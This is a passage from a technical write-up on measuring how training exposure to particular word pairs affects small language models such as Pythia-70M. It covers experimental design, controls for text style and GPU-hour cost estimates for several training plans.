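The weakness of this approach is that the model sees each pair very few times. Among pairs that occur ten times in total, those that have appeared by step 10,000 have appeared only 1.4 times on average. Lesci and colleagues found that training on a sequence had an immediate effect on the models, but they found no lasting effect in Pythia-70M. They measured the probability of sequences of about 2,000 tokens, so they could have missed a small effect on a single pair. Still, one or two occurrences probably have little effect on this model several thousand steps later.

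Researchers can improve the odds by choosing pairs that occurred just before a checkpoint. In the earlier invented example, 300 million pairs occur exactly once. About 2.1 million of them fall between any two consecutive later checkpoints, including about 100,000 in the last 50 steps before the second one. Comparing those 100,000 with pairs from the first 50 steps of the same interval would show how quickly the effect fades.

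The additional Pythia runs also let a researcher compare the same pair in models that have been trained on it and models that haven't, which controls for every fixed property of the pair. The runs use the same corpus in different orders, and van der Wal and colleagues released the data for each. A pair that occurs ten times will have appeared by step 10,000 in about five of the ten runs. With about five models on each side, the results for a single pair will be noisy, but averaging over thousands of pairs should reduce the noise.

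### What the experiments cost

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. About 45 million of Pythia-70M's parameters take part in this arithmetic, because the model looks up its input embeddings rather than multiplying by them. Training on 300 billion tokens therefore takes about 8 × 10^19 operations, or about 450 hours on one GPU at an assumed 50 trillion useful operations per second.

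| Plan for a model the size of Pythia-70M | Tokens per run | GPU-hours for 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full training on four corpora with three seeds each | 300 billion | 5,400 |
| Short training on four corpora with three seeds each | 10 billion | 180 |
| Continuing from a late checkpoint with edited text | 21 billion | 375 |

The last plan follows an experiment by Biderman and colleagues on gender bias. They reran the last 21 billion tokens of training (7 percent) for four of the deduplicated Pythia models, including the smallest, using the same text but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. This reduced the preference for stereotypical answers on one benchmark in all four models.

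For bigrams, the researcher could start from step 133,000, choose pairs that haven't appeared by then, and assign them at random to different numbers of occurrences in the remaining 10,000 steps. The model would already have learned English, unlike one trained on a small corpus. But the results would apply only to late exposure. Training adjusts the model less towards the end, and Lesci and colleagues found that models memorised the last texts best. The *Hubble* models could forget text that appeared only early in training.

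The inserted text can also bias the result. If a language model writes 100 passages containing "velvet curtain", the passages will probably share a style, and the trained model may associate that style with the pair. For each pair assigned zero occurrences, the researcher can insert the same number of generated passages that contain the two tokens in separate sentences. Tokens from seen and unseen pairs then appear equally often in generated text, and only the pairing differs.

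Results from a small corpus may not apply to a large one. In *Hubble*, models trained on 100 billion tokens memorized a text more strongly than models trained on 500 billion tokens with the same number of copies. A bigram that occurs 100 times in 10 billion tokens may therefore have a greater effect than one that occurs 100 times in Pythia's 300 billion. If only the share of the corpus mattered, 100 occurrences in the smaller corpus would be equivalent to 3,000 in Pythia's, but nobody seems to have tested this for bigrams.

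Results from a small model may not carry over to larger ones either. Lesci and colleagues could predict how the 12-billion-parameter Pythia memorized text from the 410-million-parameter one, but predictions from Pythia-70M were less accurate. They suspect this is partly because training was unstable in the smallest Pythia models. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy in models below 410 million parameters dropped between training steps 10,000 and 100,000. Anyone who finds an effect of exposure in Pythia-70M should therefore repeat the experiment at 410 million parameters before assuming that the effect holds for larger models.
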